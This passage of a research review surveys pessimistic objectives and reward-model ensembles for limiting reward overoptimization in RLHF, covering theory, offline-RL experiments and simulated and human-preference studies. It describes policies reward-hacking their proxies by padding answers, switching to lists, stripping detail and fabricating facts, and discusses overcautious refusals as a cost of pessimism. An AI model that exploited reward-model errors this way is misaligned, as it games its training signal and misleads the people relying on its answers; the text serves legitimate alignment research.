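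With n comparisons, the resulting loss is at most proportional to √(d/n) times a factor that measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's replies. Zhu and colleagues also construct a four-action problem in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one. Pessimism's loss on the same problem shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

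Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so Zhu and colleagues measure each reply against a reference point. Suppose one reply has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0), and annotators have compared them many times. The second feature's effect on reward can be estimated precisely from this data, but the first feature's effect can't be estimated at all because both replies share it. The uncertainty about either reply's score is therefore unlimited, even though the uncertainty about the difference is small. Without a reference point, the method could impose a huge penalty on a well-understood reply. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

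The bound also gets worse quickly as the range of rewards widens. It contains a factor of about 5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, but about 150 if they lie between −5 and 5, so getting the same bound with the wider range takes nearly 900 times as many comparisons. When one reply beats another almost every time, further comparisons give little information about how much better it is.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) obtains a loss of order 1/√n for people's choices over several steps. Margins are harder to construct in this setting because errors in the learned reward carry over into planning.

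Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a full neural network. They suggest substitutes, including penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point, and say their analysis provides a rationale for such penalties. Later theory suggests that this rationale is weak for the KL penalty in particular.

### Regularized selection among sampled replies

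Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how to choose among sampled replies if the reward model is accurate only on average. They measure its error, ε, as the root mean squared difference between its scores and the true rewards, over replies that the starting model writes. Rare replies hardly affect this average. If the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million reply by a full point and makes no other errors, ε is only 0.001.

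Their measure of coverage is

C = average over the target policy's replies of [ P_target(reply) / P_start(reply) ]

If the target policy always gives one particular reply, and the starting model gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method can guarantee a loss below ¼ · √C · ε on every problem. This bound is ten times larger when the target reply is a hundred times rarer.

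Best-of-n does not reach that limit in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, its loss is at most about

C · log(1/ε)/n + √n · ε

Drawing more samples raises the chance of including a good reply, which shrinks the first term, but also the chance of including a badly overrated one, which increases the second. With the ideal n, the loss scales as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible rate is ε. If ε is 0.001, the two rates give 0.01 and 0.001. Under a stricter condition, which limits the largest ratio between the two probabilities instead of the average ratio, a well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the best rate.

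The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each reply a probability of

P_start(reply) · max(0, (score − t)/β)

The threshold t makes the probabilities add up to one, and β sets the degree of caution. The model never chooses replies that score below t. Above t, the weight rises linearly with the score, whereas a KL penalty makes it rise exponentially. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, β is 0.1, and one overrated reply scores 1 while all the others score 0. If the starting model writes that reply one time in a million, the KL formula raises its probability to about 2%, while the linear formula raises it to about 0.001%.

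With the ideal β, this method's loss is within a constant factor of the minimum, and for any fixed β the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. Huang and colleagues note that in some cases no setting of a KL penalty achieves the same guarantee. But the ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers may not know.

The method treats rarity under the starting model as a sign of danger instead of estimating how uncertain each reply is. It would therefore discourage a rare, excellent reply as strongly as a rare, overrated one. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls the method overly conservative in practice for this reason.

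Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method with the small language model Phi-3-Mini on three sets of questions with known answers, using four reward models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with 8,192 samples and the weakest reward model made accuracy 5.6% worse than the starting model's, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9% better. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy slightly more, by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of question set and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the pessimistic method, since the researchers reported its results for the best β but kept n fixed for best-of-n. They suspect that the differences were small because their two measures of coverage coincide when answers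 are simply right or wrong.

### An ensemble without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduces PEPO, which adds pessimism to DPO. PEPO splits the preference data into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, using low-rank adapters. After a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, it gives each reply a probability proportional to the lowest that any policy assigns, so a reply is likely only if it is likely under every policy.

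The loss is at most proportional to √(C/N) for N comparisons, where C now measures how well the replies in the dataset cover those of the target policy. The developers do not need to know how the dataset's replies were generated. This is useful because preference datasets often contain replies from proprietary models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute.

However, the theorem explains the design without predicting how well it works on language. The proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and replies in which each entry is learned separately. The bound grows with the number of possible replies, which is enormous for text of any length. The theory also requires 59 ensemble members for one prompt with 1,000 possible replies and 95% confidence. In the experiments, two or three were enough to stop win rates from falling as training continued, and adding more made two of the models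 worse because each member had less data.

On AlpacaEval2, an automated test of instruction following, Llama trained with PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time. Llama trained with two earlier pessimistic versions of DPO won 70.7% and 69.7% of the time. With Mistral as the starting model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. All figures are from each method's best point in training.

In its exact form, PEPO samples replies from one member and accepts or rejects each at random, depending on how much the other members agree. If the members disagree widely, this takes many attempts. When the probability of acceptance is 1%, for example, it takes about 300 attempts to be 95% sure of getting a reply. The paper suggests that a model could answer "I do not know" after a maximum number of attempts, as a defense against fabricated answers. The model would then be likely to abstain when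 its members disagree widely, and they may do so even when one of them has a correct answer.

### What the guarantees leave out

These theorems limit how much true reward a policy can lose compared with some other policy, but they don't directly limit how often it refuses harmless requests or how bland its answers are. If the true reward heavily penalizes needless refusals, the theorems limit them indirectly, but only where the data cover the better answer. On an unfamiliar subject, the permitted loss may be so large that a policy could refuse every question and still satisfy the guarantee.

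Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for preference data and the guarantee for PEPO also average over prompts, so the average loss could be small even if the model often refuses prompts on a few subjects, such as medicine or computer security. The bound from Huang and colleagues applies to each prompt separately, but it is loose for prompts where the starting model rarely writes the best replies.

### Experiments on control tasks

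Researchers have tested pessimism extensively on simulated robots and video games, where they can run the trained policy and measure its true return. Most of these methods learn a Q-function, an estimate of the total future reward after taking an action in a given state. The training target for each action includes the Q-function's own estimate of later rewards, so an overestimate at one step spreads to earlier steps.

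Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), by Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the training loss that lowers value estimates for actions the policy favors and raises them for actions in the dataset. The first version puts every action's estimate below its true value. The researchers preferred a second, less conservative version that keeps only the policy's average value estimate below the true average.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests CQL on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks in which 100 is roughly an expert's score. The table compares CQL with imitation, which copies the actions in the data, and with the best of four other reinforcement learning methods.

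| Task and data | CQL | Imitation | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, random and expert data | 91.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| One-legged hopper, random and expert data | 110.5 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| Medium-sized maze | 61.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two-legged walker, mediocre data | 79.2 | 6.6 | 81.3 |
| Running robot, expert data | 104.8 | 107.0 | 108.2 |
| Robotic hand turning a pen, cloned data | 39.2 | 56.9 | 26.5 |

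CQL's advantage was greatest when the data mixed good and bad behavior. It was slightly behind on some datasets from a single policy, and well behind imitation on one of the pen tasks. Results on Atari games were also mixed. With 1% of the available data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q\*bert, while the better of two ordinary methods scored 384. With 10% of the data, CQL scored lower than one of those methods on Seaquest (3,674 to 3,937) and Asterix (156 to 189).

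Imitation is in a sense the most cautious policy, since it never prefers an action merely because its estimated value is high. It scored best on the pen task and nearly worst on the walker with mixed data, so the right amount of caution seems to depend heavily on the data.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows one way in which CQL can be too cautious. On datasets that mixed random and expert behavior, its performance fell as the share of random data rose. The reason probably lies in how CQL measures distance from the data. If a policy always takes an action that has probability p in the data, its penalty is proportional to

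1/p − 1

This is 1 if the data contain the action half the time, but 19 if they contain it 5% of the time. In a large dataset, 5% may still mean thousands of examples, enough to estimate the action's value precisely. The penalty therefore treats the action's value as uncertain just because the action is uncommon. The 2021 paper's remedy includes a cap on this distance, so that a policy can move away from poor behavior without the penalty growing indefinitely.

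The regularizer that Huang and colleagues use for language models has the same form. For a policy that always gives one reply, it equals (1/p − 1)/2, where p is the starting model's probability of giving that reply. By analogy, it could restrict a policy most when the starting model usually writes mediocre answers and only occasionally a very good one. The control experiments make this concern plausible but do not test it on language.

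Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) penalized uncertainty more directly in *MOPO*. They trained an ensemble of models to predict how the environment responds to each action, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the predictions were uncertain. Their method did well even on tasks that differed from the one for which the data had been collected. A pessimistic policy can depart from the behavior in its dataset if the uncertainty estimate shows where doing so is safe.

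In an early comparison of predicted and actual returns on three tasks, Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum over several Q-networks still tended to overestimate returns, while CQL's predictions stayed below the actual returns. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, then found that the minimum could substantially outperform earlier methods if the ensemble was large enough, though some tasks needed as many as 500 networks. With independent, normally distributed errors, the minimum of 500 estimates averages about three standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.16 for five. The researchers then added a training term that made the networks respond differently to changes in the action, which cut the number of networks needed to as little as a tenth.

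Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) showed in *Why So Pessimistic?* that ensembles can misjudge uncertainty because of how their members are trained. Many methods train every Q-network toward the same pessimistic target, computed from the whole ensemble. The networks are then no longer independent, so their disagreement doesn't measure uncertainty properly. The researchers proved that shared targets can even make estimates too optimistic. When each network learned from its own targets and the policy maximized a lower confidence bound, the method beat well-tuned competitors by a wide margin on difficult maze tasks.

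Reward models do not have this problem, because they learn from human choices, not their own predictions. But the same researchers also tried ensembles whose members share parts of a network to save compute, and these performed worse than fully separate networks. Reward-model ensembles that share parts in the same way may therefore lose some of the independence that the penalty relies on.

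## Simulations where a larger reward model stands in for people

Researchers cannot measure the quality of a written answer as directly as they can measure a simulated robot's return, so most simulations of cautious objectives for language models use the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues. Coste and colleagues first tested ensembles this way, and several later studies follow their design.

### The first test of WCO and UWO

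Coste and colleagues used publicly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model was trained on human preferences. The policy generated two replies to each of about 46,000 instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which reply was labeled as preferred.

Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so the researchers made a second version of the data in which 25% of the labels were wrong. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4, and ran PPO for 3,000 steps. PPO with the largest reward models ran for 6,000 steps because the policy changed more slowly.

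In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score above the average for a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization. Mean optimization overoptimized when the labels were noisy, though its final score was much higher than the single-model average. The clean-label result is weak evidence on whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, because the researchers had trouble producing any with the number of samples they could practically draw.

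The percentages also depend on where the gold score's zero is set. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% improvement, but if every score were one point higher, the same rise would be only a 21% improvement. Win rates do not depend on the zero point. On noisy labels, WCO's reply had a higher gold score than a single reward model's choice for 58.3% of prompts.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. WCO and UWO reduced it but did not stop it on their own, and they worked best with a small KL penalty. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to stop overoptimization, with no notable loss in gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the weight had to be 20 times as large (0.2), and the final gold score was considerably lower.

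With noisy labels, the variance of the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximized their mean, but only about 20% under UWO, even with a mild λ of 0.1. Mean optimization evidently moved the policy toward replies that the reward models disagreed about. UWO directly penalizes variance, so the smaller rise isn't by itself evidence of better answers, but the gold scores improved too.

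The results held under several changes. Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score, and ensembles improved it further. Four reward models noticeably outperformed three, while a fifth added little. Most reasonable values of λ worked. WCO and UWO also remained effective with 35% of labels wrong, and in PPO runs of 10,000 steps with a KL weight of 0.01. Coste and colleagues conclude from the longer runs that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, which is a strong claim to base on one setup.

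With an ensemble, developers also don't have to guess which reward model is safe to use. In best-of-n, only some of the five reward models led to overoptimization, and their errors on held-out preference data did not predict which ones. The model with the highest validation loss, for example, did not lead to overoptimization.

### Separating caution from averaging

An ensemble could help just because averaging cancels some of its members' errors, so a fair test of caution compares it with optimizing the mean of the same reward models. Coste and colleagues report win rates against single reward models, which allow this comparison. The figures below all come from training on noisy labels. The last column gives mean optimization's margin above a 50% win rate as a share of UWO's margin.

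| Method and reward model size | Mean | UWO | Share achieved by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 68% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% | 95% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 94% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% | 9% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% | 47% |

In best-of-n, most of the improvement came from having several reward models, and caution added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. In PPO, more than half of the improvement came from caution. WCO's results were similar to UWO's where both can be compared with the mean. WCO's figures there were 58.3% in best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter models and 57.9% in PPO with the smallest models.

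A likely reason for the difference is that PPO compounds the reward model's errors, whereas best-of-n can only choose among replies the starting model writes. Mean optimization also needed a stronger KL penalty than WCO and UWO. In PPO with the 44-million-parameter models and noisy labels, its best KL weight was 0.1, ten times theirs.

The PPO differences are less certain than the best-of-n ones, with standard deviations of about 3 to 4 percentage points for PPO and about 1 for best-of-n. The standard deviations measure how much the win rate varied among the five single-model opponents, so they don't show how much it would change with five newly trained reward models.

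A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. Mean optimization's average gold score can therefore fall in best-of-n while its win rate matches WCO's, for example if a small share of its replies become very bad.

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy against the same ensemble with and without a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores. Over four random seeds, the policy trained on the mean score alone overoptimized significantly. With the penalty, overoptimization disappeared and the gold score was higher, although the proxy score was lower.

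They also explain why a KL penalty can fail to stop a bad reply. Suppose the starting model writes a reply once in 1,000 attempts, and the trained policy now writes it once in 2,000. The logarithm of the ratio is −0.69, so the KL term adds 0.69β to that reply's reward instead of subtracting from it. If the policy samples the reply and the reward model overrates it, both terms encourage the policy to write it more often. An uncertainty penalty still discourages the reply, provided the reward models disagree about it.

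Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too conservative about good replies that differ only slightly from the training data, but they did not measure how often this happened.

### Cheaper ensembles

Reward models that share most of a network need less memory, but their disagreement may be less informative. Even separate models may be too similar. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and attributed this partly to fine-tuning all the members from one language model.

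Zhai and colleagues saw signs of this problem in ensembles of low-rank adapters. As PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, an ordinary adapter ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. The uncertainty therefore did little to distinguish good replies from the overoptimized ones that appeared at a divergence of roughly 50 to 100.

Their remedy is a training term that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks the adapters' matrices into one matrix and rewards a high ratio of that matrix's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to the size of its entries. If all the adapters are copies of one another, this ratio is low because the stack contains no more independent directions than a single adapter. With this term, uncertainty rose more gradually as the policy moved.

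The effect on accuracy was modest. With 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on human judgments of helpfulness, a single fully fine-tuned model predicted 68.5% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary adapter ensemble and 72.0% for a diversified one. With the smaller reward models used for summaries, both ensembles scored 69.7%. Diversity is mainly meant to make the members disagree about unfamiliar replies, rather than to improve accuracy.

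Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, shared more of the network. Their reward model has one 1.3-billion-parameter body and three linear scoring heads, and the reward is the lowest of the three scores. They compared it with a single reward model and with three complete ones, using PPO and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The single model led to overoptimization. Averaged over three seeds, the three heads reached about the same gold score as the three complete models, and they needed one pass through the preference data instead of three.

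This result is encouraging for ensembles that save compute by sharing parts of the network, because sharing had made ensembles worse in the control experiments. But Ahmed and colleagues did not train a policy on the mean of the three heads, so they can't separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of having several heads. They also limited the full ensemble to three members because, they said, earlier work had found no benefit from more. Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable improvement from a fourth, so a full ensemble of four or five might have done better than the three heads.

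### Collecting new preferences during training

All these experiments collected preferences once and left the reward models fixed. Coste and colleagues asked whether ensembles would help as much if developers retrained the reward model on the policy's latest replies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the current policy wrote replies to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO again.

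In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round it stayed positive even that far from the starting model, and the best method was to train one reward model on all the preference data collected so far. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the newest one. WCO and averaging both did much better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, and by the fourth round they came close to the method that pooled all the data.

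New preferences reduced overoptimization without explicit pessimism. They correct the reward model on replies where the policy has started to exploit it, while a cautious objective only steers the policy away from those replies. But some overoptimization remained after four rounds, and the gains shrank after the third. The comparison also differs from an ordinary test of WCO because the older reward models were not trained on the newer policies' replies. A low score from one of them may just reflect outdated training data.

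### A penalty for unfamiliar words

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that WCO and UWO are too weak, because all the reward models may overrate an unfamiliar reply, and too broad, because they also change the scores of familiar replies that a single reward model could judge well.

Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), checks each token against the replies the reward model was trained on. The reward model has a second output that predicts the next token in those replies. If that output gives a token a probability below one in 10,000, BSPO treats the token as unsupported and assigns it a value lower than any legitimate reply could receive. PPO then trains the policy to avoid it. Once the policy has stopped using unsupported tokens, this penalty doesn't change the values of other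 tokens.

The check does identify replies that the proxy reward model scores less accurately. In three PPO runs, the researchers compared the policy's replies with the starting model's replies to the same prompts. The proxy ranked the two replies in the same order as the gold model in 72% to 76% of cases when the policy's reply contained only supported tokens, but in 58% to 62% when it contained at least one unsupported token.

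Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. WCO and UWO still overoptimized, each using four reward models that differed only in random seed. BSPO's gold score kept rising and ended highest. BSPO also did best when 15% of the labels were wrong and on the instructions Coste and colleagues had used. On those instructions, WCO and ordinary PPO overoptimized even earlier.

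These results do not necessarily contradict those of Coste and colleagues, who found that WCO and UWO needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization. Dai and colleagues treat the KL penalty as a separate baseline and do not mention one when describing the ensembles. If they used no penalty with the ensembles, the two studies' results are consistent. Comparing the new method with WCO plus a small KL penalty would have been a stronger test.

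In another experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o judge the policies in place of people. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

WCO prevented most of the decline seen with ordinary PPO, but it barely improved on the starting model. Too little improvement from training is the mildest of the three drawbacks of caution. BSPO's result suggests that the reward model could have supported a much better policy than the one WCO found.

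BSPO can also be overcautious. Training improved more slowly when the researchers raised the threshold to one in 1,000, and they suggest the higher threshold may have made BSPO reject acceptable tokens. A precise answer may need a word or number that is improbable in its context, such as the name of a rare drug, and BSPO could discourage it for that reason alone.

### What a gold model can miss

A gold model can score millions of replies, but its scores can be wrong. Coste and colleagues published sample answers from their best-scoring policies, including replies to a request for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO on a single reward model repeated several times that the airport is "a major hub". The WCO policy's answer was more varied, but it placed Seattle–Tacoma International Airport 43 miles away and listed an aquarium in California as a nearby attraction. The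 UWO policy placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south of downtown.

In this example, caution reduced the repetition but did not make the answer accurate. The cautious answers were full of specific details rather than bland, but many of those details were false. A policy with a high average gold score can therefore still fabricate facts, though two published prompts are too few to show how common such errors were.

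The gold model and the proxies are also the same kind of network, and the proxies learn from the gold model's choices. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies will learn to do the same, and a policy that pads its answers will seem to improve. The question-answering experiment by Zhai and colleagues partly avoids this problem because its reward models learned from human labels. But its 3-billion-parameter gold model was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward models and had learned partly from the same human dataset.

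Wrong labels in these simulations are also simpler than real disagreement. Reversing a quarter of the labels at random favors no particular kind of reply, so the errors tend to cancel out as the data grow. But people may disagree much more about some subjects than others, or consistently prefer a certain style, and more data would not remove either pattern.

The models were also small, with policies of at most 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues found that the policy's size did not change the shape of the overoptimization curve, which is some reason to expect similar behavior in larger models, but they did not test cautious objectives.

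None of these studies measured refusals or blandness. The instructions used by Coste, Ahmed, Wolf and their colleagues were also poorly suited to measuring refusals. Ahmed and colleagues describe most of them as everyday questions with well-defined answers, such as the number of planets in the solar system, which a model has little reason to refuse.

The closest measure to blandness is reply length, which Dai and colleagues tracked during training. Under UWO, replies grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under ordinary PPO, perhaps because all four reward models scored long answers higher. WCO's replies were shorter, which the researchers attribute to its conservatism. Length alone cannot show whether those replies left out padding, useful detail or both.

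## Experiments on human preference data, and errors all reward models share

Experiments on human preference data are better for finding the errors that a whole ensemble shares, because reward models trained on people's choices cannot inherit a gold model's biases. Most of these experiments still use a larger model to judge the results.

### Reward models with a common origin

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and in a random sample of the training data. If disagreement among the members reflects gaps in what they have learned, then training on the comparisons they disagree about most should improve accuracy more than training on randomly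 chosen ones. But with 4,096 labels from a pool of about 93,000 comparisons, selecting by disagreement made the ensemble no more accurate than selecting at random.

To find out whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They checked whether an ensemble's members disagreed most where its predictions were furthest from that truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched perfectly, was 0.25 in an ensemble of 3 and at most 0.36 in an ensemble of 42. Even at 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in error. They attributed the weak correlation to the members' common pretraining and, extrapolating from their results, guessed that an ensemble might need thousands of members to estimate uncertainty well.

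Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. An ensemble could therefore contain five models with different pretraining, or five that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

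The experiments used three tasks. In the first, the policy summarized Reddit posts, and in the second, it wrote the next turn of a conversation as a helpful assistant. The reward models for both tasks learned from human comparisons of outputs. In the third, the policy summarized news articles, and the reward models judged whether each summary was consistent with its article. These reward models learned from labels on whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

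### Agreement on test data, disagreement after optimization

On held-out data, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries, for example, predicted 71.4% of human choices correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. These figures would give a developer no reason to prefer one model to another.

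The models differed much more on the replies that optimization selects. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the winner. Reward models with different pretraining gave the winners 2.35 on average, which is only about three quarters of the apparent gain. Those with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, or nearly nine tenths of the gain, probably because they shared some of the errors that had helped the winner. Larger reward models still differed in this way.

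When choosing the best of 64 summaries, two 3-billion-parameter reward models with the same pretraining agreed only 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining agreed 26% of the time. Agreement also fell during RLHF, most when the KL penalty was weak.

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The preference data determine how a reward model scores typical replies, but many scoring rules fit the data equally well and score unusual replies differently. The random seed determines which of these rules the reward model learns, and the policy then adapts to that rule's errors.

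### Diversity mattered more than caution

An ensemble can exploit this kind of disagreement. The researchers compared ensembles of five reward models with single ones. Their main judge was T5-XXL, a model in the 11-billion-parameter class, trained on the same preference data as the reward models. With the largest reward models and 64 samples, best-of-n using a single reward model produced a better summary than the starting policy for 85.3% of prompts. Using the mean score of five models with different fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and using the mean of five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%.

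The next table compares the aggregation rules for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. It gives win rates against the starting policy, with 64 samples for summaries and 32 for the assistant.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Mean | Mean − 1 standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
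| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse than the mean overall. The two conservative rules slightly outperformed the mean only for summaries with smaller reward models, where the researchers suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem. On the assistant task with the largest models, the mean improved on a single model by 3.7 percentage points and the minimum by only 1.3, so taking the minimum lost about two thirds of the ensemble's benefit. These differences are small, but most of them favor the mean.

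In the simulations by Coste and colleagues, cautious aggregation mattered more in PPO than in best-of-n, so best-of-n is a mild test of it. Eisenstein and colleagues report RLHF results for the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, but not for the minimum. The table below shows the judge's average score at the weakest KL penalty they used with each reward model size. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a task.

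| Task and reward model size | Single model | Same pretraining, mean | Same pretraining, mean − 1 SD | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean − 1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −1.19 | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |

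Subtracting a standard deviation raised the score in four of the eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four, while pretraining the ensemble members differently raised it in all eight. With the smallest reward models, even the diverse ensembles overoptimized. On the assistant task, doubling the KL weight from 0.025 to 0.05 raised the score of the diverse mean ensemble from 1.22 to 1.75, so the ensemble did not replace the KL penalty.

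The judge may also have been too generous, because it learned from the same data as the reward models and could make the same mistakes. The researchers therefore asked PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare replies. It also preferred the ensembles to single models, but it found more reward hacking in RLHF than the T5 judge did. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that experiments on real preferences are less favorable to ensembles than the simulations by Coste and colleagues were.

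The later paper *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) provides the missing test of the minimum in PPO. Fu and Xue trained ensembles of four 1.1-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and used each to train a policy with a KL weight of 0.01. They compared these policies with one trained on their own reward model, which merges several specialized subnetworks into one, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. The policy trained on the ensemble's mean won 17.6% of comparisons and lost 22.0%, the UWO policy won 13.7% and lost 23.9%, and the WCO policy won 11.5% and lost 28.3%. The order was the same against a policy trained on a second version of their reward model, though there the mean policy, alone among the three, won more often than it lost.

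This comparison is indirect because the three policies were each compared with a common opponent, not with one another. Fu and Xue also describe ordinary Bradley–Terry training and mention no step to give the reward models a common zero, without which the minimum can be misleading. Still, their results contradict the simulations, in which caution accounted for more than half of the ensemble's benefit in PPO. The random label noise in those simulations may explain part of the difference. Such noise causes scattered errors, which a penalty for disagreement can detect, but the penalty can't detect a preference that all the models have learned from the annotators.

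### Hacks that no ensemble stopped

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for signs of these shared errors in the trained policies' replies and found five ways the replies differed from both the starting policy's output and the preference data. They tracked each difference during RLHF with 770-million-parameter reward models, for the individual members of a diverse ensemble and for the ensemble's mean.

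On the assistant task, the policy began answering with lists, which made up about 50% of its replies after training on the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of replies were lists, and the share was roughly the same among preferred and rejected replies, so annotators had shown no preference for them.

RLHF doubled the length of Reddit summaries and of the longest passage they shared with the original post. In this dataset, the summaries annotators preferred were already slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more, and RLHF amplified both tendencies.

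Training for factual consistency instead made the news summaries shorter, with fewer numbers, and this happened quickly with every member of the ensemble. A summary that leaves out the date, the sum of money and the number of people involved has fewer details to get wrong. Ensembles improved little on single models in this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this is because all the reward models favored this simple strategy.

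The loss of detail is a form of blandness, but worst-case scoring did not cause it, since summaries also lost detail when the policy maximized the ensemble's mean or a single reward model. The reward models measured only factual consistency, so the reward did not favor an informative summary over an empty one. The models may have scored these summaries correctly, because a vague summary can be perfectly consistent with its article.

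Taking the minimum cannot prevent these hacks if every member of the ensemble scores the hacked reply above the honest one. The member that gives the hacked reply its lowest score gives the honest reply an even lower one, so the honest reply has the lower minimum and WCO picks the hack. A penalty for disagreement can reverse the order, but only if the members differ enough about how much better the hacked reply is. Lists may be an exception, because only three of the five reward models, used alone, drove the share of lists to about 50%. The other two might have restrained a policy trained on the minimum, but the researchers tracked only the mean.

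### Why the members agree when they are wrong

The members of an ensemble tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but disagree too little about cases far from their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on this pattern and argue that RLHF moves a policy into these distant regions, where all the reward models extrapolate the same trend.

An invented example shows how weak the penalty can be there. Suppose five reward models have learned from short answers that each extra sentence adds 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 or 0.12 points, but extra sentences actually stop helping after the fifth. For an answer with L extra sentences, the mean score rises by 0.1L and the variance is 0.0002L². WCO uses the lowest score, which still rises by 0.08 points per sentence without limit. UWO with λ = 0.5 gives 0.1L − 0.0001L², which rises until L reaches 500. The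 models disagree more as the answer grows, but at any plausible length their shared error grows much faster than their disagreement.

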